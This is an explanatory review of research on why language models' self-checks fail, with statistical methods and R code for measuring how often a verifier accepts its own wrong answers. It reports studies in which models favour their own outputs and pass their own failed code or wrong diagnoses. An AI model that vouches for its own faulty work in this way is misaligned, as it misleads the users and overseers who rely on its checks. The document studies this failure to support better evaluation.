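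These baselines apply to a particular case, not to the average over all questions. The odds ratios from a mixed-effects regression are *conditional*, meaning they compare a model's own error with another model's error when the question and everything else in the regression are the same. A *population-averaged* odds ratio compares the overall acceptance rates for own and other errors. It is closer to 1 than the conditional odds ratio, even if the own-error effect is the same on every question.

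*Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) shows how this happens with a hypothetical medical trial. The trial has two equally large groups of patients, and treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 5 in each. In one group the odds rise from 1 to 5, so the probability rises from 50% to 83.3%. In the other the odds rise from 10 to 50, and the probability rises from 90.9% to 98.0%. Across both groups, the average probability rises from 70.5% to 90.7%, which gives an odds ratio of only 4.1. The comparison is unbiased, but averaging the probabilities before computing an odds ratio gives a different result from computing the odds ratio within each group.

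Statisticians call this property *non-collapsibility*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining medical trials, explains that mixing populations always pulls the odds ratio towards 1, and does so more strongly when people's baseline risks differ more. For self-checks, the equivalent of baseline risk is the probability that a verifier would accept a wrong answer to a given question.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give an approximate conversion. The population-averaged log odds ratio is the conditional one divided by

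√(1 + 0.346σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the random intercepts. If a regression has several independent random intercepts, their variances add up. With a total variance of 4, the divisor is 1.54, so a conditional odds ratio of 8.53 becomes a population-averaged one of about 4.0, and 2.32 becomes 1.7. With a variance of 1, they become 6.3 and 2.1. Jin and colleagues don't report the variances, so readers cannot convert their estimates this way.

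Non-collapsibility may also help explain why the adjusted odds ratio of 56.2 is much larger than the average error rates suggest. A false acceptance rate of 71% and a false rejection rate of 19% give an odds ratio of about 10. The adjusted odds ratio compares candidates within the same settings, while the average rates combine lenient and strict models.

The most useful figure for deciding whether to use a self-check is how many extra errors get through. Researchers can calculate it by predicting the acceptance rate for a model's own errors, predicting it again as if another model had written them, and subtracting the second rate from the first. Both predictions should average over the distribution of random intercepts. Pavlou and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of setting the intercepts to zero, which made predictions too extreme in their simulations.

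### What could distort the estimates?

#### Questions that the verifier could not answer

Comparing how a verifier judges its own errors and other models' errors can confound which model wrote the answer with whether the verifier could answer the question correctly. The verifier's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, but other models' errors include some from questions it got right, where it may easily spot a wrong answer.

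Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of wrong answers to questions it got wrong and 30% of wrong answers to questions it got right, whichever model wrote them. It therefore accepts 80% of its own errors. If a quarter of the other models' errors come from questions it got right, it accepts 67.5% of theirs. The odds ratio for accepting its own errors rather than theirs is 1.9, not far below the lowest of the six estimates, even though authorship has no effect on what the verifier accepts.

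The question-and-verifier term only partly solves this problem. A random intercept is supposed to be unrelated to the other variables in the regression, but this one is related to `self`, which can be 1 only on questions that the verifier got wrong. Pavlou and colleagues call this "confounding by cluster" and recommend adding the variable's average within each cluster. In the crossed design, adding a simpler variable, `failed`, has nearly the same effect. It is 1 if the verifier got the question wrong and 0 if it got it right.

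The effect of `failed` matters because errors can be coupled without favouritism. If a verifier misses errors in any model's answers to questions that it cannot answer itself, its check will still tend to fail where its own answer failed. A regression with both variables can estimate the two effects separately.

Hard questions also have a large influence on the result. A question that all six models got wrong contributes 36 verdicts, while a question that only one got wrong contributes six. Jin and colleagues' questions drew 4.4 wrong answers on average. Pavlou and colleagues suggest including cluster size as a variable when it is related to the outcome. Here that variable would be the number of models that got the question wrong.

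#### Identical wrong answers

On a yes/no question, every model that is wrong gives the same answer. If the author's name is hidden, the verifier receives the same text each time and will usually give the same verdict. The regression still counts one copy as the verifier's own error and the rest as other models' errors, so it understates the own-error effect. Counting each copy as new evidence can also make the confidence interval too narrow.

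It is better to merge copies of the same answer into one candidate and treat it as the verifier's own if the verifier gave that answer. Yes/no questions then cannot separate the effects of `self` and `failed`, because every model that failed gave the same wrong answer. Separating them requires questions with at least two different wrong answers.

#### Mislabelled answers

A right answer labeled as wrong can also create a false own-error effect. The model that wrote it will probably accept it, while models that don't know the answer may reject it.

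The labels in the medical audit seem accurate enough to rule out mislabeled answers as the main explanation. Suppose that 2% of the answers labeled "wrong" were right, in line with the human check, and that the models that wrote these answers accepted all of them while other models accepted half. Suppose also that every model accepted 60% of the real errors. The false effect would then be an odds ratio of only 1.04, or 1.24 if 10% of the answers labeled "wrong" were right. Mistakes in the datasets' reference answers are harder to rule out.

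#### The choice of models

Each own-error effect depends on the other models in the pool, because their verdicts show how convincing the errors are. In the two-model example, C's verdicts determined whether the regression assigned the whole effect to A or split it between A and B. A model's odds ratio of 3 could therefore change if other models joined the pool.

The regression may underestimate B's own-error effect if C is closely related to B. C might accept B's errors for the same reasons that B does, which would make those errors look convincing to models in general. Jin and colleagues' pool includes two related pairs, Qwen with Lingshu and Gemma with MedGemma, so some of their estimates may be too low.

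Spiliopoulou and colleagues included a separate term for answers by other models from the judge's family. They found that some judges that favoured their own answers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also favoured answers by other models in their family. The same kind of term would work in the crossed design.

#### Effects that vary

The regression estimates one own-error effect per model and assumes it is the same on every question. If it varies, the confidence intervals may be too narrow. A *random slope* allows for this by letting the effect of `self` differ between questions, just as a random intercept lets the baseline differ.

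In *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) simulated experiments and analyzed them without a random slope that the model needed. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was 17% with four observations per unit in each condition and 40% with 16. These simulations used continuous measurements rather than yes/no verdicts, so the exact rates don't carry over.

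The two versions of the medical audit show how much slopes can affect the interval. The earlier version let the effect of a wrong candidate vary by model, dataset and type of question, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 261 around the odds ratio of 57.4. The current interval of 51.1 to 61.9 can only describe the average for the six models, because they differ too much from one another for such a narrow interval to describe language models in general.

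Adding every possible slope is not always best. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, notes that slopes tend to reduce false positives but may also make real effects harder to detect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding slopes for conditions that vary within an item unless the software then fails to find a stable solution. When researchers have to simplify a regression, Barr advises keeping the slope for the effect they are testing.

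#### Intervals and multiple tests

Jin and colleagues report *Wald intervals*, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated log odds ratio. These assume that the uncertainty is symmetrical on the log scale, which is less safe for a model such as HuatuoGPT-Vision that rejects so few wrong answers that a few rejections can determine the estimate. One alternative is to resample whole questions, repeat the regression on each sample and see how much the estimates vary. Another is Bayesian regression, which gives a full distribution for each effect. Dubois and colleagues recommend Bayesian regression when data are limited, and provide an open-source package for it called HiBayES.

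Testing six models also gives six chances of a false positive. If none had an own-error effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 26%. Jin and colleagues use the *Holm correction*, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next smallest below 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* cautions that another common correction, Tukey's test, loses its exact guarantee in mixed-effects regressions.

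### How to run the analysis

The following procedure uses six models, A to F, and adds the corrections described above to Jin and colleagues' regression.

1. **Collect the answers.** Have every model answer the same questions, including plenty that allow more than one wrong answer. Save the answers so that they cannot change. Score them against a reference, and have a person who cannot see the verdicts check a sample of the labels.
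2. **Collect the verdicts.** Merge identical wrong answers to the same question. Give every wrong answer to every model in a fresh context, with the same prompt and no mention of the author. Also collect verdicts on right answers, so that you can report each verifier's false rejection rate.
3. **Prepare the data.** Make a table with one row for each verdict on a wrong answer. Set `accept` to 1 for an acceptance, `self` to 1 if the verifier gave that answer, and `failed` to 1 if the verifier got the question wrong. Set `related` to 1 if a relative of the verifier gave the answer and the verifier did not. The columns `by_A` to `by_F` show which models gave it, since a merged answer can have several authors. Code all of these as numbers, 0 or 1.
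4. **Fit the regression.**

```r
library(lme4)

fit <- glmer(
  accept ~ verifier + by_A + by_B + by_C + by_D + by_E + by_F +
    dataset + verifier:self + verifier:failed + related +
    (1 | question) + (1 | answer) + (1 | question:verifier),
  data = d, family = binomial,
  control = glmerControl(optimizer = "bobyqa")
)
```

5. **Extract the own-error odds ratios.** This code also gives Wald intervals and Holm-corrected p-values.

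```r
b <- summary(fit)$coefficients
b <- b[grepl(":self", rownames(b)), ]

data.frame(
  odds_ratio = exp(b[, 1]),
  low        = exp(b[, 1] - 1.96 * b[, 2]),
  high       = exp(b[, 1] + 1.96 * b[, 2]),
  p_holm     = p.adjust(b[, 4], method = "holm")
)
```

6. **Convert the effects to percentage points.** The code below takes each model's own errors, predicts how often the model accepts them, and subtracts the prediction for the same errors if an unrelated model had written them. It averages over the random intercepts, as Pavlou and colleagues recommend.

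```r
own <- subset(d, self == 1)
s   <- sqrt(sum(as.data.frame(VarCorr(fit))$vcov))
u   <- qnorm(ppoints(200)) * s

p <- function(x) {
  eta <- predict(fit, transform(own, self = x), re.form = NA)
  rowMeans(plogis(outer(eta, u, "+")))
}

tapply(100 * (p(1) - p(0)), own$verifier, mean)
```

7. **Test how stable the results are.** Replace `(1 | question)` with `(1 + self | question)` to let the own-error effect vary between questions. The code in step 6 works only for the version with random intercepts alone. Then repeat the original regression without `failed`, without the yes/no questions, and with each model removed from the pool in turn. If an estimate changes a lot when one model leaves, it depends heavily on that model.

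It helps to decide beforehand how small an effect would be negligible. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention for regressions of this kind, under which log odds ratios between −0.18 and 0.18 (odds ratios between about 0.84 and 1.20) count as negligible. With more than 100,000 verdicts, an effect can be statistically significant and still fall in this range.

A report of the results should include:

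- the number of questions, distinct wrong answers and verdicts
- the acceptance rate for every pairing of verifier and generator
- each verifier's false rejection rate
- the odds ratios for `self`, `failed` and `related`, with intervals
- the variance of each random term, so that readers can convert the odds ratios
- the extra acceptance of own errors in percentage points
- the results of the tests in step 7

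## Why does a model accept its own errors?

Models accept many wrong answers, both their own and other models', but they accept their own more readily, with odds ratios of 2.3 to 8.5 in the medical audit. These two results may have different causes. For example, a verifier that makes little use of an image will accept other models' errors as easily as its own, which explains a high acceptance rate but not why models accept their own errors more often.

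Jin and colleagues do not establish what causes the excess, but they name shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes. Their follow-up tests and several studies of how models judge text and code narrow the list.

### The model makes the same mistake twice

The simplest explanation is that the model lacks a fact or cannot make out a detail that it needs for both the answer and the check. If so, the model should repeat the mistake when it answers the question again without seeing its first answer, a procedure called *re-solving*.

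Jin and colleagues tested this on answers they knew to be wrong. In their main results, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original mistake or were compatible with it. A separate diagnostic sample of 1,503 wrong answers gave a similar figure and also shows how often the model recovered:

| Result of re-solving | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Same or compatible mistake | 75.7% |
| Different or unresolved mistake | 16.0% |
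| Right answer | 8.3% |

On questions with two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, yet the models corrected only 13.9% of their mistakes.

Agreement between the two answers is also a poor test of correctness. When Jin and colleagues accepted an answer whenever the two agreed, they accepted about 90% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, averaged over the five datasets. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, they instead applied this test only to answers that the ordinary self-check had accepted. This removed about 10% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 5% of the right ones.

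Repetition alone does not prove a gap in the model's knowledge. The PMC-VQA test ran at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. Given the same image, question and prompt, a model at this setting will tend to repeat its answer even if another answer was almost as probable.

Sampling many answers avoids this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's default answer to each question with 15 randomly sampled answers. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors left for a check to catch.

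Self-consistent errors are also harder to catch. Tan and colleagues had four models rate the probability that their own answers were true. The chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one averaged 0.79 for inconsistent errors and 0.66 for self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. This suggests that the model has less internal evidence of these mistakes, not just that it fails to report the evidence it has.

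Shared gaps can cause an own-error excess only if they also differ between models. If every model had the same misconception, they would all accept each other's errors. In the one pair Tan and colleagues describe, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The low overlap must be partly due to Llama's size, since a model five times as large will get many of these questions right.

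A model can accept its own error because it uses a faulty definition, not only because it lacks a fact. Suppose a model treats any 14-line poem as a sonnet. It writes 14 lines of free verse when asked for a sonnet. When asked to check the poem, it applies the same faulty definition, counts the lines and accepts it. A model with a stricter definition would reject the poem.

### How much can a check add if the cause is shared?

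An idealised argument shows what a shared gap rules out. Suppose a model gives the answer it considers most likely, based on everything it can extract from the question. Call this information E. If the verifier works only from E, its verdict V satisfies

P(right | E, V) = P(right | E).

Given E, the verdict adds no information about whether the answer is right. The check can still help a user, who does not see E, for example by rejecting an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. But it cannot find the mistakes among answers that the model rates as equally likely to be right. If 100 such answers each have a 90% chance of being right, the check cannot identify the roughly ten that are wrong.

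The argument assumes that the generator has already extracted everything it can and that the verifier receives nothing new. The first assumption fails when a model checks a solution to a cubic equation by substituting x = 4, because the substitution uses information in the question that the generator failed to use. The second fails when the verifier runs code or looks up a source, since either can give it new information.

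A less idealised version gives a numerical limit. Suppose that a share q of the model's errors look just like right answers to the verifier, so it accepts both at the same rate a. If it accepts the remaining errors at rate f, its false acceptance rate is

FPR = qa + (1 − q)f.

Even if the verifier catches all of the remaining errors (f = 0), the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is only a/(qa) = 1/q. Re-solving repeated 76% of errors. If q were also 76%, the ratio would be at most 1.32. In the medical audit, about 41% of answers were right. At that value of q, a perfect check of the remaining errors would raise the share of right answers to 48% among accepted answers. The real check raised it to about 45%.

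The repetition rate probably overstates q, though. A model may make the same factoring mistake on every attempt and still catch it by substitution. The limit of 1.32 applies only when the check cannot avoid the original mistake.

### Does the verifier use the evidence?

Another possibility is that the verifier has the information but uses it poorly. For a question about an image, it might approve any plausible-sounding answer without checking it closely against the image.

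Jin and colleagues tested whether verifiers use the image by replacing each image with the most similar other one from the same dataset, matched by question type where possible. A verifier that ignored images would accept all the same answers after the swap. Across all 30 settings, the verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. In a smaller diagnostic sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these figures were 74.3% and 79.6%, a gap of 5.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 9.9).

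The image therefore affects the verdict, but changing it removes false acceptances only slightly more often than correct ones. The test cannot establish much more, because a similar image may show the same finding, in which case the verifier is right to keep accepting a correct answer. A more informative test would use replacement images that an expert had confirmed to lack the finding.

The verifier may use the image but focus on the wrong part of it. To test this, Jin and colleagues used human annotations to mark the relevant region in some images and to crop others to that region. Marking the region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8. Neither change clearly helped the verifiers tell right answers from wrong ones. But the test had only 194 model-question pairs,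 and the interval for marking runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 11, so a useful improvement is still possible.

A third test supplied the evidence in words. The question was whether the centre of an annotated region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Five models judged right and wrong answers to such questions on 40 images, with one of three levels of help:

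| Extra information | Clear verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The coordinate on the other axis | 53% |
| The coordinate that settles the question | 60% |

The useful coordinate helped, and the gain remains if missing verdicts count as failures, but it was small. A model given a point's horizontal position should not need the image to determine whether the point is on the left, yet the verdicts were still wrong 40% of the time. These models often failed to turn the relevant fact into the right verdict, so poor perception cannot be the whole problem.

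Phi-4, the least lenient of the six models, gives an even clearer example. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that it had accepted and paired each with a different answer to the same question. When they proposed each answer in turn, Phi-4 accepted both in 187 pairs (73%). In 68 of the 255 pairs, the two answers were yes and no, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of those. In these cases its verdict depended more on the proposed answer than on the image.

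This explains much of the leniency in the audit, but not why a model would accept its own errors more readily than other models' errors. A verifier that accepts whatever answer is in the prompt should accept other models' answers too.

### Do models prefer their own answers, right or wrong?

A model might accept its own errors because it favours all of its own answers, right or wrong. The crossed design in the previous section contains only wrong answers, so it cannot test this.

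Jin and colleagues therefore ran a smaller version with 1,200 answers, half of them right and half wrong, in equal numbers for every model and dataset. All six models judged every answer, which gave 7,200 verdicts. For each verifier, the table gives the extra acceptance of its own answers compared with other models', in percentage points:

| Verifier | Own wrong answers | Own right answers | Difference (95% interval) |
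|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | +36.0 | +10.0 | +26.0 (11.3 to 40.7) |
| Lingshu | +18.7 | +4.8 | +13.9 (3.3 to 24.5) |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | +18.1 | +8.1 | +10.0 (3.5 to 16.6) |
| Qwen3-VL | +14.0 | +13.1 | +0.8 (−12.7 to 14.3) |
| MedGemma | +13.0 | +14.0 | −1.0 (−14.4 to 12.4) |
| Phi-4 | +5.8 | +12.9 | −7.1 (−21.1 to 6.9) |

All six models also accepted their own right answers more readily. On average, the preference for their own answers was 7.09 points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2.21 to 11.97), and the paper concludes that general self-preference cannot fully explain the own-error effect.

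The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. The average preference was 17.6 points when the answer was wrong and 10.5 when it was right, so it was more than half as large even when the model had made no mistake. The difference also depends heavily on Gemma-4, and would average 3.3 points without it. MedGemma shows no difference here, although it had the largest own-error odds ratio in the full crossed design.

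The choice of scale also matters. Verifiers already accept most right answers, so acceptance of those answers has less room to rise in percentage points. HuatuoGPT-Vision's difference disappears when measured in odds ratios, where the ratio of its preference for wrong answers to its preference for right ones is 0.99. Gemma-4 has the highest ratio, at 3.52, but no model's ratio is statistically significant after correction for six tests.

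This pattern can also arise without any preference for the model's own output. Suppose a verifier accepts 85% of answers that match the answer it would give and 60% of those that don't. Its own answers all match, so it accepts 85% of them, right or wrong. Other models' right answers will match fairly often, because models get many of the same questions right. Their wrong answers will match less often, because there are many ways to be wrong. If 60% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong answers match, the verifier accepts 75% of the right ones and 67.5% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate is then 10 points higher for its own right answers and 17.5 points higher for its own wrong answers, almost exactly the averages in the experiment.

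These shares are invented, so the close match is not evidence that models work this way. But the match does mean that the experiment cannot show whether a model favors its own output or just favors answers that agree with its own conclusion. Separating the two requires wrong answers to the same question that reach the same conclusion but come from different models.

### Uncertainty can look like self-preference

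In many studies of self-preference, a model, called the *judge*, chooses between its own answer and another model's. Choosing its own answer when the other is better counts as bias. But a judge that cannot tell which answer is better may choose at random. It will then choose its own answer in half of the cases where the other is better, which looks like strong favouritism.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate self-preference from other reasons a judge might vote for a worse answer. They start with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for that one. Self-preference can't explain votes for the worse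 answer in the second comparison, because neither answer is the judge's. They subtract the second probability from the first to get the self-preference.

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave its own wrong answers 54.1% of the vote on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It gave other models' wrong answers, the control, about 34%, so the excess for its own was 20.0 points. Llama-3.2-3B showed no self-preference. It gave its own wrong answers 30.6% of the vote and other models' wrong answers about five points more.

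The paper describes its overall result in two incompatible ways. Its abstract says that about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant and that these cover 89.6% of total self-preference. The introduction instead attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and the conclusion says that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The detailed results support the introduction and conclusion, because the control reduces apparent self-preference by just under 90% on average across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summarisation.

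This average understates how much self-preference remains in some models. The reduction exceeds 100% when a judge favours other models' wrong answers over its own, and these cases offset the ones where a real preference remains. The reduction was 63% for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, and Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The larger models generally kept more of their self-preference than the small ones.

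#### How the control compares with the crossed design

In the crossed design, the other models' errors can come from questions that the verifier got right, but the verifier's own errors cannot. Roytburg and colleagues' control addresses this weakness by using only questions on which the judge did worse than the reference, both when the judge sees its own answer and when it sees a substitute.

However, unlike the crossed design, the control doesn't adjust for how convincing each model's errors are. A strong judge's errors are likely to be more convincing than the substitutes, so it may vote for its own more often even if it doesn't favour them for being its own. This could be why self-preference seemed to remain mainly in the larger models.

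Roytburg and colleagues tried to limit this problem by taking substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. On mathematics, code and MMLU combined, the excess was then 2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Only the excess for Qwen2.5-72B is about twice its standard error.

They also tried substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed, which comes close to the test that the medical experiment lacked. If judges merely agreed with their own conclusions, the excess should disappear. It did for eight of the 11 models, but it remained at 8 to 13 points for the same three large models. Something about the text itself, such as its reasoning or style, seems to matter for those three. The sizes are uncertain because the averages in this part of the paper do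 not match those in its main results, and the substitutes' reasoning may also have been less convincing.

The two designs complement each other. A crossed design restricted to questions that every model got wrong would remove both problems, but it would test only hard questions. Adding the variable `failed` to the regression, as in the previous section, has much the same effect and keeps the other questions.

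Neither approach fully establishes how models check single answers. Roytburg and colleagues gave their judges a better answer alongside the worse one, whereas a verifier in a self-check receives only the answer it is checking.

### Familiar style and self-recognition

Models might also favour text that reads like their own, or recognise that they wrote it. They could do either without being told who wrote the text.

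Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether showing which model wrote each answer changes how much models favour their own. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 200 of the questions, the models also ranked the answers with the names visible, and the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

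A model can favour its own answers without labels showing who wrote them, so hiding the labels does not make it an impartial judge. But the study has no independent measure of which answers were better, and its review by doctors is incomplete, so we cannot conclude from it that the models were accepting errors. If a model writes thorough answers and also ranks thorough answers highly, it will favour its own answers even if it cannot identify them as its own.

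Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a program can score. Twelve models wrote code for problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Each model then read every program and judged whether it would pass particular tests. The table shows how often some of them passed code that had actually failed:

| Judge | Own failed tests accepted | Unrelated models' failed tests accepted | Ratio |
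|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6% | 8% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall and had by far the highest ratio. Part of that ratio must come from the kind of mistakes it makes, because it failed few tests and those tended to be hard to judge. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to accept its own failures as to accept Claude Sonnet 4.5's, with a wide 95% interval of 3.1 to 12.8. Like the control by Roytburg and colleagues, this comparison accounts for how hard the tests are but not for how convincing each model's errors are.

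On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1. The shared-gap explanation predicts a low ratio here, because a model can check for commas without relying on the understanding that led to the mistake. A general preference for familiar style should have raised the ratio here too.

Pombal and colleagues tested three possible causes directly:

- **Self-recognition.** Nine open models guessed whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. On IFEval, the two ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to distinguish.
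- **Familiarity.** *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model, so a low value indicates familiar text. If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 among texts of similar perplexity. For the most familiar quarter of texts, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The models' own outputs were rarely unfamiliar to them, so the other quarters say little.
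- **Length.** On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for each model's shortest programs and 5.32 for its longest. Longer programs may be harder to judge, or they may give the model more of its own reasoning to agree with.

The self-recognition result is only a correlation, although it looks like the strongest evidence for this explanation. A model may be more likely to label a program as its own when it judges the program correct, and it would accept such a program anyway. To show that recognition causes acceptance, an experiment would have to change recognition directly, for example by training a model to recognise its own work, and then measure whether the model accepts more of its errors.

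### Which explanations remain possible?

The best-supported explanation for why self-checks fail on the same questions as the answers is that the model has the same gaps in knowledge or ability when it checks as when it answers. This explains why re-solving a question repeats most mistakes and why a model has trouble detecting errors it makes consistently. If different models have different gaps, this can also make a model accept its own errors more often than other models' errors.

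Style probably explains little of the excess in the medical audit, because the prompt asked for concise answers, and a short diagnosis or a plain "yes" has little style to recognise. Programs and essays have far more, and for these the evidence from larger models does not rule out a real preference for their own text. But a model's agreement with its own reasoning could explain much of that apparent preference. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it may predict the wrong output for the same reason it wrote the wrong code.

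Small vision models accept answers at high rates no matter who wrote them, and poor use of evidence is still a likely cause. In older studies that made models choose between two answers, uncertainty on hard questions explains most of the models' preference for their own answers. But uncertainty alone cannot make a model prefer its own wrong answer to an equally convincing one from another model.

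An experiment could separate belief from style by varying the conclusion and the wording independently. Researchers would take questions that a verifier had answered wrongly and write out both the verifier's conclusion and another model's wrong conclusion, each in both models' styles, giving four wrong answers per question. If acceptance depends on the conclusion, the cause is a shared belief, and rewriting the answer before the check will not help. If it depends on the wording, rewriting should remove much of the excess acceptance.

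## Does a fresh context make the check independent?

A fresh context removes one cause of missed errors but not others. Models often let a mistake stand in their own earlier turn but notice the same mistake in a user's message. Moving the answer to a new conversation avoids this problem, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacked when it answered.

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, which special markers divide into turns assigned to roles such as the user or the model. A researcher can therefore put the same words in either role. If the model corrects an error in a user's turn but not the same error in its own, missing knowledge can't explain the failure, because both corrections require the same knowledge.

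### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran this test on 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. In one condition, Tsui wrote an error into the model's answer and let the model continue. In the other, the user's message contained the question and the same wrong answer, and the model replied. In one example, the model ended its turn without correcting the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the claim was in its own answer, but replied that the answer is 2 when the user made the claim.

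The errors came from three sets of problems:

- 286 trivial questions with simple slips, such as an answer that is off by one
- 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with a reasoning error that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the solution
- 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model had really made

Tsui counted how often each model reached the right final answer despite the error, and defined the "blind spot" as

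1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allow text to be inserted into their own turn, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

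The two conditions differ in more than who seems to have made the mistake. A user's message calls for a reply, while nothing in the model's own turn prompts it to look back. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effects of these differences. Neither prompt included a request to look for mistakes, so the 64.5% describes how models behave without one, not how often a requested self-check fails.

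A small cue was enough to remove most of the blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, even though the word gives no hint of what the mistake is. The table shows how often three models recovered from errors in their own turn, compared with versions of the same models that reason at length:

| Model | No cue | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
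| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 86% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |

These results cover only answers with errors, so they don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which matters just as much for a check.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the median example contains no words that typically introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This fits the finding that reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

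Experiments on two small models also link the effect to conversational role. Tsui measured the difference in the models' internal activations between the two conditions, then subtracted it while each model processed an error in its own turn. The models corrected more errors, while a random change of the same size mostly had no effect. "Wait" barely shifted the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

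*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation, but it treats a model's own error as a disturbance in its activations and a user's error as fixed text. Both are fixed text in Tsui's experiment, so the explanation doesn't apply to it.

### Errors that the model made itself

Tests with inserted errors show that a model can fail to use knowledge it has. They are a poor guide to how much a fresh context helps with real mistakes, which the model may have made because it lacked the knowledge.

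Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these errors into a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

Tsui treats the errors the models caught as ones they already knew enough to catch. But some of the improvement may come just from a second attempt. In the medical audit, re-solving alone corrected 8.3% of wrong answers. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but neither change helped with most mistakes.

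### When the model has to check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In other conditions, they kept the same audit instruction but added a copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task. In ten of these, at least one outside role significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the claim. The best role for each combination raised this rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, with Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics, the rate rose from 0% to 87% when the claim appeared as a memory entry.

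Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried repeating it inside the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B, this raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points, and presenting the copy as a memory entry added another 46.7 points. Part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Putting it in simple tags that gave it no role raised the rate from 17% to 40%, while the memory entry raised it to 70%.

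However, the models' final answers hardly improved. They had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Position therefore had more effect on whether a model reported the error than on whether it could solve the problem. This still matters for a verifier, whose job is to report errors. The experiment used only 30 tasks per combination. All were chosen because the model had left the error uncorrected before the audit, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

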